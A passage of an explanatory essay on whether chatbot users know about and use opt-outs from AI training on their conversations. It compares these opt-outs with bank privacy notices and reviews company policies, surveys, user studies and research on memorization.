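Business customers who use OpenAI's API, a service that lets developers build its models into their own software, can choose to share their inputs and outputs with OpenAI. In return, OpenAI gives some of them free daily tokens, the units of text it charges for. This is close to the bargain Lacker expected between banks and their customers. OpenAI doesn't have to offer consumers anything extra, because it can use their conversations unless they object.

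Businesses probably get a different default from consumers because they have more bargaining power. They also have trade secrets and customer data to protect, and many would refuse to buy a service that trained on them. The free chatbot that consumers get in return for their data is a weaker explanation, because people who pay for a personal subscription to ChatGPT or Claude have the same default as those who use the free version.

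### Anthropic's change of default

Under its earlier policy, Anthropic would train on a consumer's conversations only if the person had "explicitly opted in". Under new terms, announced in late August 2025 and effective in September, it may train on conversations unless the user turns off the setting that allows this. Wheeler (2025) compared the old and new terms in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, written for Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks such changes.

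Anthropic emailed users about the main changes and showed existing users a pop-up in Claude. The pop-up had a large "Accept" button for the new terms and, in smaller type below, a training switch that was already on. Anyone who clicked "Accept" without turning the switch off agreed to training. Users could postpone the decision, but they had to choose by a deadline to keep using Claude. Anthropic extended that deadline from September 28 to October 8.

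Wheeler calls this a move to opt-out, while Tom's Guide calls it an opt-in because users had to make a choice. Both descriptions have some basis. Existing users couldn't be enrolled just by ignoring an email, so they were more likely to notice the change than someone who threw away a bank notice unread. But the easiest way to get back to Claude was to click a button, which also meant agreeing to training.

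It's hard to say how much the preset switch mattered. The experiments on survey invitations disagreed about the effect of preselecting an answer, and they asked people about only one thing, whereas a Claude user could accept the new terms without noticing that the pop-up also asked about training. Anthropic could have avoided this with two equally prominent buttons, neither preselected, as Apple does for tracking.

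The training switch also controls how long Anthropic keeps conversations, which is 30 days with training off and up to five years with it on. King and colleagues warn that stored conversations can interest hackers, police, or opponents in a lawsuit. Someone who leaves the switch on to help improve Claude accepts those risks for much longer, and might have chosen differently if Anthropic had asked about storage separately.

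The case also shows that a favorable default may not last. Someone who chose Claude in early 2025 because it didn't train on conversations without permission had to decide again within months. The disclosure did at least reach the people it affected, though whether a company may lawfully change its terms like this is a separate question.

### What an opt-out leaves untouched

Suppose Dana, the bank customer from the earlier example, has used a personal ChatGPT account for a year and now turns off the training setting. OpenAI promises not to train on her new conversations, with some exceptions, but makes no such promise about those from the past year. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Hired Contractors To Review ChatGPT Chats* (2026) reports that opting out doesn't remove earlier conversations that were already eligible for training.

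OpenAI may have already trained a model on some of those conversations, and it can't easily remove them from that model. Others may still be in storage, and OpenAI could exclude them from future training. A bank opt-out is stronger in this respect because it also covers information collected before the request. If the same rule applied to OpenAI, Dana's opt-out would protect every conversation the company hadn't used for training yet.

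She also can't find out which conversations it has used. The mathematician Andreas Thom raised this problem in September 2026. He and his colleagues had talked to ChatGPT before OpenAI announced a result on non-sofic groups, his specialty within abstract algebra. OpenAI acknowledged that the result relied heavily on earlier work by Thom and his colleague Gábor Kun. Thom asked the company whether his conversations could have been in the training data, but he said its reply only addressed whether anyone had accessed his chats directly.

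According to InternetUA's *Математик Андреас Том просить OpenAI довести, що вона не використала його роботу* (2026), a Ukrainian account of a story in The Verge, OpenAI said that its researchers and agents didn't see other mathematicians' work before it was public, but it couldn't completely rule out that de-identified data from the use of its products had helped improve its models. This doesn't show that the mathematician Andreas Thom's conversations contributed anything, and his published work may be a sufficient explanation. But Thom pointed out that removing a name from a conversation doesn't remove the mathematical idea in it. Opting out could have kept his ideas out of training only if he had done it before those conversations.

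Even though Dana has opted out, OpenAI may train on an entire conversation if she gives any reply in it a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. She might discuss a medical diagnosis for an hour, ask for a dinner recipe in the same chat, and click thumbs-up on the recipe, accidentally allowing OpenAI to train on the part about her diagnosis too.

A rating is of little use without the question and the reply, so there is good reason to collect some context. But many people probably think they are rating a single reply. The exception for ratings is also easy to miss. OpenAI has two pages titled *How your data is used to improve model performance*. The one on its main website, updated in March 2026, explains the opt-out without mentioning ratings, though the one on its help site does mention them. Anthropic has a similar exception for conversations that users send as feedback.

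Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic may use conversations flagged by its safety software to improve its internal trust and safety systems, even if the user has opted out of training. Anthropic's policy doesn't define exactly what triggers a flag or require the company to tell the user about it.

Some exception of this kind is reasonable, because otherwise people who wanted to misuse Claude could keep their conversations out of the systems meant to detect misuse. Banks can likewise share data to prevent fraud without offering an opt-out. But safety software can flag a harmless conversation by mistake, and the user may never learn that the opt-out didn't cover it.

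OpenAI also continues to store Dana's conversations in her chat history. To keep a new conversation out of both her history and training, she can use Temporary Chat, which OpenAI stores for 30 days, according to King and colleagues. Claude and Grok have similar modes. These are useful for sensitive questions, but the user has to remember to turn them on beforehand.

How opting out affects storage varies between companies. Anthropic keeps conversations for a shorter period, 30 days, if the user opts out. If people have reviewed a conversation, Google separates it from the user's account and keeps it for three years by default. King and colleagues found that every company they studied appears to keep some conversations indefinitely, mostly for safety investigations or quality checks.

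People may also read the conversations used to train a model. In *Inside 'Project Lily'*, an article for the news site 404 Media, Cox (2026) reported that contractors were reading ChatGPT users' prompts to help improve OpenAI's models. His evidence included leaked internal documents and real prompts, some of which contained sensitive personal information.

*Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the contractors rate the chatbot's replies. They don't see usernames, but they can see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which sometimes includes earlier uses of the chatbot and roughly where the user lives. OpenAI says it first removes personal information with software called Privacy Filter, but acknowledges that the software can make mistakes and miss unusual identifiers.

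Dana's opt-out should keep her new conversations out of this kind of review, if OpenAI selects only conversations eligible for training, as IBTimes UK's report suggests. Her older ones could still be included. The opt-out also doesn't prevent staff from reading conversations for other reasons, such as a safety investigation.

OpenAI didn't answer when 404 Media asked where it tells users that people may read their chats, but it pointed to a help page after the story came out. King and colleagues had found that OpenAI did discuss human review in its policies in 2025. Users probably had trouble finding that information. Google displays a line in Gemini saying that people review some saved chats. Anthropic told reporters that people review chats from users who have the training setting on, after account identifiers are removed.

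### Reports that ChatGPT's switch turned back on

In September 2026, some ChatGPT users reported on Hacker News, a technology forum, that they had turned training off and later found it on again. *ChatGPT Trains on Your Chats by Default* (2026), an article on The AI Downside, an anonymous site about AI's harms, describes their reports. The person who started the discussion said they had kept a note of when they changed the setting. Another said they had turned it off the week before, and a third said they found it on after resubscribing and updating the app. Several others, especially in the EU, said theirs had stayed off for months or years.

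These reports are unconfirmed, and some people may have misremembered their setting or checked a different account. People with a problem are also more likely to join such a discussion, so it can't show how common the problem is. If the setting did change, the cause could be a fault during an update or subscription change rather than a deliberate act by OpenAI. Using a different device shouldn't be the cause, because OpenAI's *Does the "Improve the model for everyone" setting sync* confirms that the setting applies to the whole account.

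An OpenAI employee replied that the company takes "a great deal of painstaking care to respect people's privacy", but didn't explain the reports. Such disputes would be much easier to settle if users could check a dated record of every change to the setting.

OpenAI answered a different complaint more directly that week. The developer Edoardo Contente worried that people had to opt out both in the app and on the privacy portal. Thomas Sottiaux of OpenAI called this "flatly false" and said either was enough. This matches OpenAI's documentation for ChatGPT conversations.

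The two methods don't always cover the same products. According to OpenAI's March 2026 page, opting out on the portal also applied to Sora, its video generator, but using the switch in ChatGPT didn't. Codex, its coding agent, has a separate setting for training on the full environment it works in. Neither method changes that setting, so a programmer could opt out of training on ChatGPT conversations and still let OpenAI train on a Codex environment.

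### Filling in the bank form for ChatGPT

If OpenAI had to use the bank model form for personal ChatGPT accounts, it could easily adapt the title to "What does OpenAI do with your personal information?" It could also list the in-app setting and the privacy portal in the form's instructions for opting out.

The "What?" box would be less useful. Banks fill it in from a fixed list of data types, but ChatGPT users can type or upload almost anything. OpenAI would have to write something like "anything you enter", which is accurate but wouldn't help people compare ChatGPT with other chatbots.

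A bigger problem with the disclosure table is that it covers sharing with other companies, and OpenAI might not share conversations with anyone when it trains a model on those it already holds.

| Row on the bank form | Entry for ChatGPT | What a user would learn about training |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday business purposes | Yes; would cover contractors who rate replies | Very little, because the row doesn't mention training or human review |
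| The company's own marketing | Depends on OpenAI's marketing | Nothing |
| Joint marketing with other financial companies | Depends on whether it has such partners | Nothing |
| Affiliates' everyday business: transactions and experiences | Depends on what it shares with affiliates | Nothing about OpenAI's own training |
| Affiliates' everyday business: creditworthiness | No obvious equivalent | Nothing |
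| Affiliates' marketing | Depends on its affiliates | Nothing |
| Nonaffiliates' marketing | Depends on what it shares with advertisers | Nothing |

An AI company could truthfully answer "no" in all six of the lower rows and still train on every conversation. To tell users about training, the form would need new rows, such as these:

| Possible new row | Does OpenAI do this? | Can the user limit it? |
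|---|---|---|
| Train our models on your new conversations | Yes | Yes, with the switch or on the portal |
| Train on eligible conversations from before you opted out | Yes | Not with the switch |
| Train on a whole conversation if you rate one reply | Yes | Yes, by not rating replies |
| Have people read conversations to help improve our models | Yes | Apparently, for new conversations |
| Store your conversations after you opt out of training | Yes | Partly, by using Temporary Chat |

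These answers follow the bank form's rule on reserved rights, so OpenAI couldn't use "may" to leave the matter open, and Amazon would have to answer about Nova. People could also compare services more easily. In the first new row, ChatGPT and Claude would have "yes" in both columns, while Meta AI would have "yes" in the first and, for most Americans, "no" in the second.

The bank form also doesn't say when training can start. OpenAI's help page mentions no waiting period like the 30 days bank customers generally get, so a new user who wants to keep every conversation out of training should change the setting before typing anything.

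More rows would make the form longer and harder to use, and many people in Levy and Hastak's test already struggled with the bank version. But if OpenAI added only the first new row, Dana would see that she can limit training and could reasonably assume that the switch also covers last year's conversations.

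## Do people who use AI services know about the training and the opt-out?

In the summer of 2024, only about one in seven regular chatbot users in a UK survey knew that they could opt out of training. Grosse and Ebert report the survey in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025). They recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and screened 3,270 adults who closely matched the UK population in age, gender and ethnicity. Of these, 1,166 used a chatbot at least once a week, and 906 gave usable answers to the main survey. Nearly all of the 906 used ChatGPT.

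Grosse and Ebert asked chatbot users whether the provider used their inputs to improve the chatbot and whether they could opt out.

| Question | Yes | No | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the company use your inputs to build a new version? | 35.8% | 10.5% | 53.8% |
| Can you opt out of this? | 14.1% | 9.4% | 76.5% |

The possible answers were "yes", "no" and "I don't know". The paper words some of these results differently, but the percentages appear to match the answers this way.

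Some people who answered "no" to the first question may have been right, because two-thirds of the sample used a chatbot at work and AI companies often leave business customers' conversations out of training. But more people didn't know the answer than gave a wrong one.

Anyone who deliberately opted out presumably knew that it was possible, so if the answers are accurate, at most about 14% of the sample opted out on purpose. The real share was probably lower, because some people who knew about the option would have left training on. A few others may have opted out by accident, since ChatGPT's original setting turned off training and chat history together.

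In the earlier example of Bank A, 30% of the customers who objected to data sharing noticed that they could refuse. If UK chatbot users who objected to training were no better informed than the rest, only about 14% of them knew they could refuse. The true share could be higher, because people who object may pay more attention to privacy settings. It could also be lower, because people who take online surveys for money probably know more about technology than the average chatbot user.

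Many participants protected their privacy in other ways. Of those who used a chatbot in their free time, 37% said they never used it with sensitive information, and another 13% said they always edited such information out. But 26% said they never edited out sensitive details, and an opt-out could matter a lot to these people.

### Has awareness risen since 2024?

More people may know about training now. In 2025, Anthropic showed existing Claude users a pop-up with the training switch, and new users can opt out when they sign up, according to MacRumors' *Anthropic Will Now Train Claude on Your Chats* (2025). However, only Claude users would have seen the pop-up.

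News coverage can reach more people than a notice from one company. In 2025, after Meta started training AI on Europeans' personal data, the Gallup Institute surveyed 1,000 Meta users in Germany. The privacy group noyb, which argues that Meta broke European law by not asking for consent, paid for the survey. Almost 75% of respondents had heard of Meta's plans, according to noyb's *only 7% of users want Meta to use their personal data* (2025). They may not have known how to object, but the figure suggests that low awareness isn't inevitable.

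Many people have also started using chatbots since 2024 and may have missed the earlier news. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that about half of US adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from a third two years earlier.

The search company DuckDuckGo surveyed 1,944 US adults in June 2026. In its *Survey*, 53% didn't know or weren't sure that most chatbots train on conversations by default. Comparing this with the 53.8% in the UK doesn't show whether awareness has changed, because the surveys covered different countries and asked different questions, and DuckDuckGo included people who don't use AI. DuckDuckGo also didn't report how many people knew about the opt-out, so its survey provides no update to the UK figure of 14.1%.

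People who use AI more seem to know somewhat more about it. DuckDuckGo asked about six other facts, including that employees can review chats and courts can demand them. Overall, 43% of respondents knew none of the six, compared with about a third of those who described themselves as active AI users.

Both surveys also suggest that many people dislike the training. In DuckDuckGo's survey, 58% were uncomfortable with companies using their conversations for training, and 30% were very uncomfortable. In the German survey, only 7% wanted Meta to use their data for AI. DuckDuckGo offers a rival chat service that it advertises as private, and noyb is in a dispute with Meta, so both had an interest in these results. The answers also don't show how many people would opt out, because some who are uncomfortable with training may not bother to stop it, and some who don't actively want it may not mind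 it.

### What people think the opt-out does

Even people who know about the opt-out may misunderstand it. *Hoovered up as a data point* (Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues, 2025) studied chatbot users in the UK. According to a summary in *Beyond PII* (2025), a later study of chatbot privacy, participants made little use of privacy controls, and many had mistaken expectations about what happens when they opt out of training or delete their data.

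In ChatGPT's first year, Zhang, Yao and colleagues interviewed 19 users for *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2024) and asked them to explain, sometimes with drawings, how the system used what they typed. Eight mistakenly thought that OpenAI used their messages only to judge whether ChatGPT's replies were good. Ten understood that their messages could become training data, but two of them believed that this improved only their own version of ChatGPT.

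Both mistakes make the opt-out seem less important. If someone thinks OpenAI uses a message only as a rating, they have little reason to worry that a later model might repeat something from it. One woman couldn't see how the zip code in her prompt could play any part in future replies. Someone who thinks the training affects only their own chatbot may even see opting out as a loss.

When Zhang and colleagues interviewed 19 users of AI services in August 2023, 14 had never heard that they could opt out of training. Most liked the idea once they learned of it, including some who weren't worried about anything they had typed. All but one participant found the switch in ChatGPT's settings, but using it also stopped the service from saving their chat history. A separate form let people opt out and keep their history, but OpenAI linked to it only from a help article, and no participant found it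 unaided.

Turning off training in the settings also turned off chat history, which five participants were hesitant or unwilling to give up. This design discouraged them even though they had got past almost every obstacle to opting out. By November 2023, OpenAI had replaced its opt-out form with an online privacy portal, and it later separated the training switch from chat history.

Six participants expected the opt-out to cover single conversations, like a private browsing window. ChatGPT's Temporary Chat now works roughly this way. But someone with the same expectation might still turn training off for one sensitive conversation and then turn it back on, without realizing that the setting applies to the whole account.

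These interviews involved a small number of people when ChatGPT was less than a year old, so the exact counts are weak evidence about users today. But a more recent study of people who use chatbots for emotional support shows that the confusion has lasted.

### How many people have used a training opt-out?

*The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (Kwesi, Cao and colleagues, 2026) also comes closest to measuring an opt-out rate. The researchers examined 87 chatbot apps in August and September 2025 and identified nine kinds of privacy and security controls. They then surveyed 354 US adults who used chatbots for emotional or social support at least once a month. About three-quarters of them used ChatGPT for this.

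Each person read descriptions of four of the nine controls. For each, they imagined a new chatbot that offered it, then rated how the control would affect their willingness to use the chatbot and how protected they would feel. Kwesi and colleagues also report how many people had already used some of the controls in emotional conversations.

| Control | Had used it | Willingness to use the chatbot (odds ratio) | Feeling of protection (odds ratio) |
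|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a conversation | 46% | 1 (baseline) | 1 (baseline) |
| Use the chatbot without logging in | 35% | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| Delete the account and all data | 25% | 1.07 | 1.11 |
| Training opt-out | 14% | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Run the AI only on the user's device | 4% | 0.25 | 0.35 |

The 14% comes from people who discussed unusually private matters with chatbots, which may have given them more reason to opt out, so it isn't an opt-out rate for chatbot users in general. Only about 157 people saw the question about the training opt-out, so with sampling error alone, the true figure for this group could be anywhere from about 9% to 20%. The question was also ambiguous for ChatGPT users, because the switch covers the whole account. Someone who turned it off years ago for another reason could reasonably have answered either way.

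Still, if the figure is roughly right, this group opted out more often than bank customers did in 2001, when the rate was a few percent at most. More than 14% of the group must have known about the opt-out, since some people who know about it don't use it. The UK figure of 14.1% matches only by coincidence, because it measures how many people knew about the opt-out rather than how many used it.

Kwesi and colleagues compare each control with deleting a conversation, the most common control in the apps they found. An odds ratio of 0.31 means that the odds of a higher rating were about a third as large for the training opt-out as for deletion. People could still have considered the opt-out better than no control at all, so the ratio isn't evidence that it made them less willing to use a chatbot.

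But some of the written comments suggest that reading about the opt-out worried people, because they learned from it that a company might train on their conversations. One participant feared that their words would turn up in other people's sessions whatever they chose. Some participants apparently took the opt-out as a warning, whereas some people in Levy and Hastak's test of bank notices seem to have assumed that a bank with more opt-outs shared less data. If users commonly see an opt-out as a warning, a company that clearly discloses training could look less safe than one that trains just as much but says little about it.

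Other participants didn't understand the choice. One was unsure whether their information would train only their own chatbot or everyone's, the same confusion Zhang and colleagues had found. Another said they didn't know enough about training to make an informed decision. They were confused even though they could see a one-sentence description of the control, and Kwesi and colleagues had excluded anyone who failed at least two of four questions about what the controls did.

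Among those who understood the opt-out, 24 objected that they were, as one put it, "giving out valuable data for free". An opt-out lets them withhold their data but doesn't offer them anything for sharing it.

About a third of all participants also expressed doubt that a company would honor at least one of its privacy controls, and one in six seemed to have given up on such controls altogether. This distrust is hard to dispel because users cannot check whether a company has left their conversations out of training. It gives people who object to training a reason not to bother opting out.

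The high figure for deletion shows that many of these people will use a privacy control they understand, but not that they object to training. Some deleted conversations for reasons that a training opt-out doesn't address, such as hiding them from a partner or relative who might pick up their phone, or avoiding reminders of a bad time.

### Reminders inside the chat

A bank's annual privacy notice arrives in the mail, usually when the customer isn't thinking about data sharing, but a chatbot can show the opt-out just as someone is about to send private information. Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026) tested this with ten computer science students at a US university in *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*.

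The researchers built a replica of ChatGPT as it looked in fall 2024 and gave the students everyday tasks, such as summarizing emails and searching a car lease. The documents included names, addresses and Social Security numbers, which the researchers encouraged the students to treat as real. The students didn't know that the study was about privacy.

In the first session, the training switch was in the settings menu, as it is in ChatGPT, and none of the ten students looked for it. In the second session, a panel appeared beside the chat whenever a student tried to send certain kinds of personal information. The panel had options to remove or disguise the details and shortcuts to the training and memory settings. Eight students explored these shortcuts, and four opted out of training.

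Another student said they would opt out but left training on after reading the setting's description, which matched ChatGPT's. This would fit King and colleagues' view that OpenAI's wording makes people feel guilty about refusing, though the student didn't explain the decision. A different student left training on because they had already removed most of the sensitive details.

One of the four who opted out then stopped using the panel to disguise personal information, because he trusted the company not to train on it. People who share more because they have opted out could be more exposed to risks the opt-out doesn't cover, such as a leak of stored conversations.

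The change between the two sessions is striking, but the study can't show how large the effect would be among ordinary users. It included only ten students, and all of them had the panel in the second session, so practice with the chatbot could explain part of the change. Computer science students may also understand a privacy setting better than most people once they see it.

The effect on what the students remembered was weaker. A companion paper, *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo, 2026), reports surveys of the same ten students before and after the sessions. Beforehand, two mentioned opting out of training when asked how they could protect sensitive information in ChatGPT. At least a week after the second session, only one did, although all ten mentioned masking personal details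 before sending a message, up from three.

They therefore seem to have learned more from the panel about editing their messages than about the training setting. The question was open-ended, so some might have remembered the opt-out if the researchers had mentioned it. Forgetting the opt-out also matters less than forgetting to edit, because a single reminder can be enough to get someone to opt out for the whole account, while a user has to remember to edit every sensitive message.

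### The missing opt-out rate

None of these studies counted how many users of an AI service have training turned off. The companies can count them, but none appears to have published the figure.

A simple percentage would help, provided that it left out business accounts, many of which have training off from the start. But a low rate would be as ambiguous as the bank figure. To show what it meant, a company would need to report several numbers:

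- how many personal accounts were active, and how many had training off
- how many users had opened the page with the training switch
- how many of those users turned training off, and how many later turned it back on
- what share of all conversations came from accounts with training off

If few users had opened the settings page but most of those who did turned training off, the low overall opt-out rate would reflect low awareness more than indifference. The comparison would be imperfect, since people who look for a privacy setting are more likely to want to use it. The share of conversations also matters because people who use a chatbot all day contribute far more text than those who use it once a month.

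Anthropic probably has the most useful records. It switched from opt-in to training by default and required all existing users to decide whether to allow training (Loizos, *Anthropic users face a new choice*, 2025), so it should be able to compare what the same people did under both arrangements.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 50 of 1,000 Claude users had opted in to training under the old policy, and that 700, including those 50, left it on when they saw the pop-up. The 300 who turned it off clearly objected, and the 50 had agreed both times. The other 650 had kept the default both times, so Anthropic's choice of default would have decided whether it could train on their conversations, but we still wouldn't know what they wanted. Some may never have noticed the old setting and been happy to agree once they saw the new one, while others may have clicked "Accept" without noticing the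 switch.

A company could measure how its pop-up's design affects refusals by asking a random group of users a plain question about training, with two equally prominent buttons and neither answer preselected. If 60% of that group refused, compared with 30% of users who saw a pop-up with the switch already on, then about 30% of users would be allowing training on their data only because of the pop-up's design.

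## How do conversations with an AI service differ from bank records?

Notices and defaults probably affect people in much the same way whether they come from a bank or an AI company. But an AI company holds different data from a bank and uses it differently, and its users need different protection.

### Training is a use, not a disclosure

The GLBA's opt-out covers only disclosure to outside companies, so it would not cover training on conversations that a company already holds. If Congress copied the bank rule and only replaced "financial institution" with "AI company", users would have no right to refuse training. Sharing conversations with contractors who rate replies would probably fall under the exception for service providers, and sharing them with an affiliate would require only a disclosure in the notice.

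Bank customers are in the same position when a bank trains fraud-detection software on their card purchases.

An AI company can look careful by the standard of the bank rule. OpenAI states on its consumer privacy page that it never sells user data and doesn't share conversations with advertisers or marketing partners. A bank that could say the same would answer "no" in the last row of the model form and would not have to offer a GLBA opt-out.

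The closest equivalent to a training opt-out in bank privacy law is the FCRA opt-out for affiliate marketing. After a customer opts out, an affiliate can still receive her data but can't use it to market to her. Lawmakers could build on that precedent to create a legal right to refuse training, but they would have to apply it to the company that collected the data.

Some conversations do pass from one company to another before training. Developers who build apps on OpenAI's models, for example, can share their users' messages with OpenAI in return for free tokens. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, a paper on privacy risks in language models, point out that these users usually can't know about or control this arrangement. A rule like the GLBA's would fit this case much better, because the developer discloses its customers' information to an outside company.

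A bank's fraud detector gives staff a score, whereas a chatbot produces text for hundreds of millions of people, and some companies publish their models for anyone to download. If a model can repeat part of a user's conversation to a stranger, then training on that conversation has disclosed it.

### What people tell a chatbot

A bank record is mostly fixed fields, such as a date, an amount and a shop's name, while a conversation can contain anything. Two recent studies of complete ChatGPT histories show how often conversations contain personal information.

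Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, paid 300 people in the United States and four European countries to request their data from OpenAI and donate it. The researchers used a language model to label about 756,000 turns, each a message and its reply. Users revealed personal data in 22% of turns and 35% of conversations. Health was the most common topic, at 10.1%, followed by finance at 9.4%. Mental health was fourth, at 5.7%.

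The most common types of personal data were locations (12.9%), information about family and friends (12.8%), health (11.7%), business or project details (11.5%), and personal views and feelings (10.7%). Karnam and colleagues describe these as percentages of turns, but they add up to far more than 22%, so they are probably percentages of the turns that contained personal data, although one turn can also contain several types.

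*Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) found personal information in 34.5% of 1.24 million messages collected from users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. Work and education made up a quarter of these disclosures, while family life and physical health each made up about 4%. Account credentials made up another 1.9%, or roughly 8,000 messages.

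Neither group represents all chatbot users. Karnam and colleagues accepted only people with at least 100 conversations, and both studies recruited through websites that pay for small online tasks. People with something to hide may also have declined to donate. The labels are approximate too. When Karnam and colleagues checked a sample by hand, the model's labels for personal data were correct 79% of the time. But both studies found that disclosure is routine.

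People share sensitive details with a chatbot partly because it often needs them to give a useful answer. The students Hadi Nezhad and colleagues observed tended to include sensitive information when they thought it mattered for the answer. One didn't want to use fake names because they would appear in the reply and need correcting. A bank customer doesn't have to decide what to include in a payment record, since the bank creates it automatically.

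People also value a chatbot's apparent privacy. Participants in *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), a study of chatbots and mental health, often described telling a chatbot things they wouldn't tell another person. A licensed therapist has a legal duty to keep such things confidential, but an AI company doesn't, and a court can order it to hand over the conversation.

In a survey reported in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), more than 80% of respondents rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive. They considered these conversations more sensitive than emails and social media posts, but less sensitive than Social Security numbers, health details, and texts and phone calls. Banks hold some of the information rated more sensitive, including Social Security numbers, so people don't consistently regard chatbot conversations as more private than bank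 records.

### What a model can infer

Removing names and other identifiers makes a conversation safer to use, but the remaining text can still reveal a lot about its author. Zaman and Garimella removed messages in which people stated facts such as their age, gender or religion, then had a language model guess the country, gender and age group of 1,057 users from the rest. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and combine how often the guesses were right with how many of the true cases the model found.

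| What the model guessed | Always guessing the most common answer | Simpler statistical software | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Age group (four options) | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

When the model correctly inferred a user's country or gender, the first 5% of that user's messages was enough for most users. The country result is less impressive than it looks, because Brazilians often write in Portuguese, and the paper's description of its method suggests that place names may have stayed in the messages. Knowing that someone is a man in India also does not come close to identifying him.

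The errors followed stereotypes. The model inferred from technical questions that the user was male and often placed fluent English speakers in the United States. It correctly identified only half of the women and none of the 59 people aged 45 or older. A company that used such guesses to target advertising would expose some users and misjudge others.

Other records can also reveal personal traits. For 212 of the Indian users, Zaman and Garimella compared ChatGPT histories with Google and YouTube histories. Conversations were the best source for guessing age, education and voting preference, while searches were better for gender, religion and income. The study didn't include bank records, but payments to a clinic, a church or a political campaign would also reveal a good deal about a person. The clearer difference is that a conversation can include a patient's description of her symptoms,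 which a record of her payment to a clinic doesn't contain.

### People who never see the notice

Suppose Dana asks ChatGPT how to support her brother, who has just entered rehab for a gambling addiction. She describes his debts, his marriage and what he said to her the night before. Her brother has no ChatGPT account, so he gets no notice, and it is Dana who controls the setting that lets her chats be used for training.

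The study *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025) calls this problem interdependent privacy, because one person's privacy depends on what another decides to reveal. It seems common, since information about family and friends was the second most frequent type of personal data in Karnam and colleagues' study.

Bank records and conversations with an AI service both contain information about other people. If Dana sends her brother $500, her bank records his name, but the GLBA doesn't make him a customer of that bank. The bank's record shows his name and the amount, whereas if Dana tells an AI service about the transfer, she may also explain why he needed the money.

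OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* says that people in certain jurisdictions can object to its models processing their personal information. Dana's brother could use this only if he lived in one of those jurisdictions and suspected that someone had written about him. A better notice might make Dana more careful, but it would still leave the choice to her.

### How training makes a conversation hard to remove

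A bank opt-out can't recall a list that the bank has already sold, but the company that bought it could still find Dana's row and delete it. A model trained on Dana's conversations doesn't store them in a row that the AI company could find and delete.

Each batch of training text shifts the model's numbers slightly, and later batches shift the same numbers again. Any effect of Dana's conversation is therefore spread across billions of numbers and mixed with the effects of everything else. The only sure way to remove that effect is to go back to a version of the model from before it was trained on the conversation and repeat the later training without that text, which is very expensive for a large model.

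Training on conversations usually has a general effect on a model, such as slightly better answers to questions about addiction. But sometimes a model retains a passage closely enough to reproduce it, which researchers call memorization. Getting a model to output a memorized passage is called extraction.

A model produces text one token (a word or part of one) at a time. The chance that it produces a whole passage is the product of each token's chance, given the tokens before it. The model will produce a 50-token passage about 61% of the time if each token has a 99% chance, but only about once in a quadrillion attempts if each has a 50% chance. A model can therefore guess each word of a private message quite well without anyone ever seeing it produce the whole message.

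A model can also produce a passage from its training data without having memorized it, because some text is easy to predict. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) separated memorization from prediction by comparing passages a model had trained on with similar ones it hadn't. They tested OLMo 2, whose training data is public, on Wikipedia articles. It correctly produced the next ten tokens for 7.5% of the passages it had trained on and about 1.8% of those it had never seen. About a quarter of the apparent memorization was therefore prediction, and earlier studies that relied on such short passages probably overstated how much models memorize.

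The same method can also reveal memorization that extraction misses. Cooper and colleagues found that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B could count as having memorized some 50-token book passages even if it would produce them only about once in 10<sup>27</sup> attempts, because it was even less likely to produce comparable text it hadn't seen. No one could extract such a passage by asking for it. Memorization this weak poses little risk to Dana, but a failed extraction doesn't prove that the model has memorized nothing.

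### Which text models memorize

Earlier research summarized in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found that models memorize more as they get larger and as a passage appears more often in the training data. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found that chatbots on the market in 2025 could reproduce long passages of some well-known books, although most of their tests recovered 10% of a book or less. Copies and quotations of a famous novel appear all over the internet, but Dana's conversation may appear in the training data only once.

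Mireshghallah and Li think the threat of word-for-word leaks from pre-training is overrated, especially for text that appears fewer than four times in the training data. Pre-training is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge, varied collection of text, usually going through it only once or a few times.

They are more worried about fine-tuning, the later stage in which a company adapts the model to a task such as answering questions. Fine-tuning uses less data, often goes over it several times, and comes last, so no later training dilutes its effect. It also commonly includes data from users. The risk of sharing a conversation therefore depends on the stage in which the company uses it, and users can't tell which stage that is from a switch labeled "Improve the model for everyone".

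The risk also differs between people. *TRAP* (2026), a study of how models memorize private details, describes an audit of medical imaging models. On average, the auditors could barely tell better than chance whether a patient's images had been in the training data, but they could tell almost perfectly for some patients, who came disproportionately from underrepresented groups. Something similar could happen with conversations, because training data may contain thousands of questions about back pain but perhaps only one about a rare disease in a language with few speakers.

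None of these results comes from conversations that a chatbot company trained on. Only the company knows which conversations it used, so outsiders can't make the comparison that Cooper and colleagues made for Wikipedia, between text a model was trained on and text it wasn't. How often chatbots repeat their users' conversations is unknown, though it is probably very rare for a typical conversation.

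### Filtering and unlearning

Companies can reduce the risk before training. OpenAI (2025) describes removing duplicate content from its training data, which should help because models memorize repeated text more readily. Its Privacy Filter software detects eight categories of personal data, including names, addresses and passwords. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI releases open source model that strips personal data from text*, the software doesn't guarantee anonymity in the legal sense and has trouble with languages other than English. OpenAI recommends human review for sensitive uses, but this requires another person to read the text.

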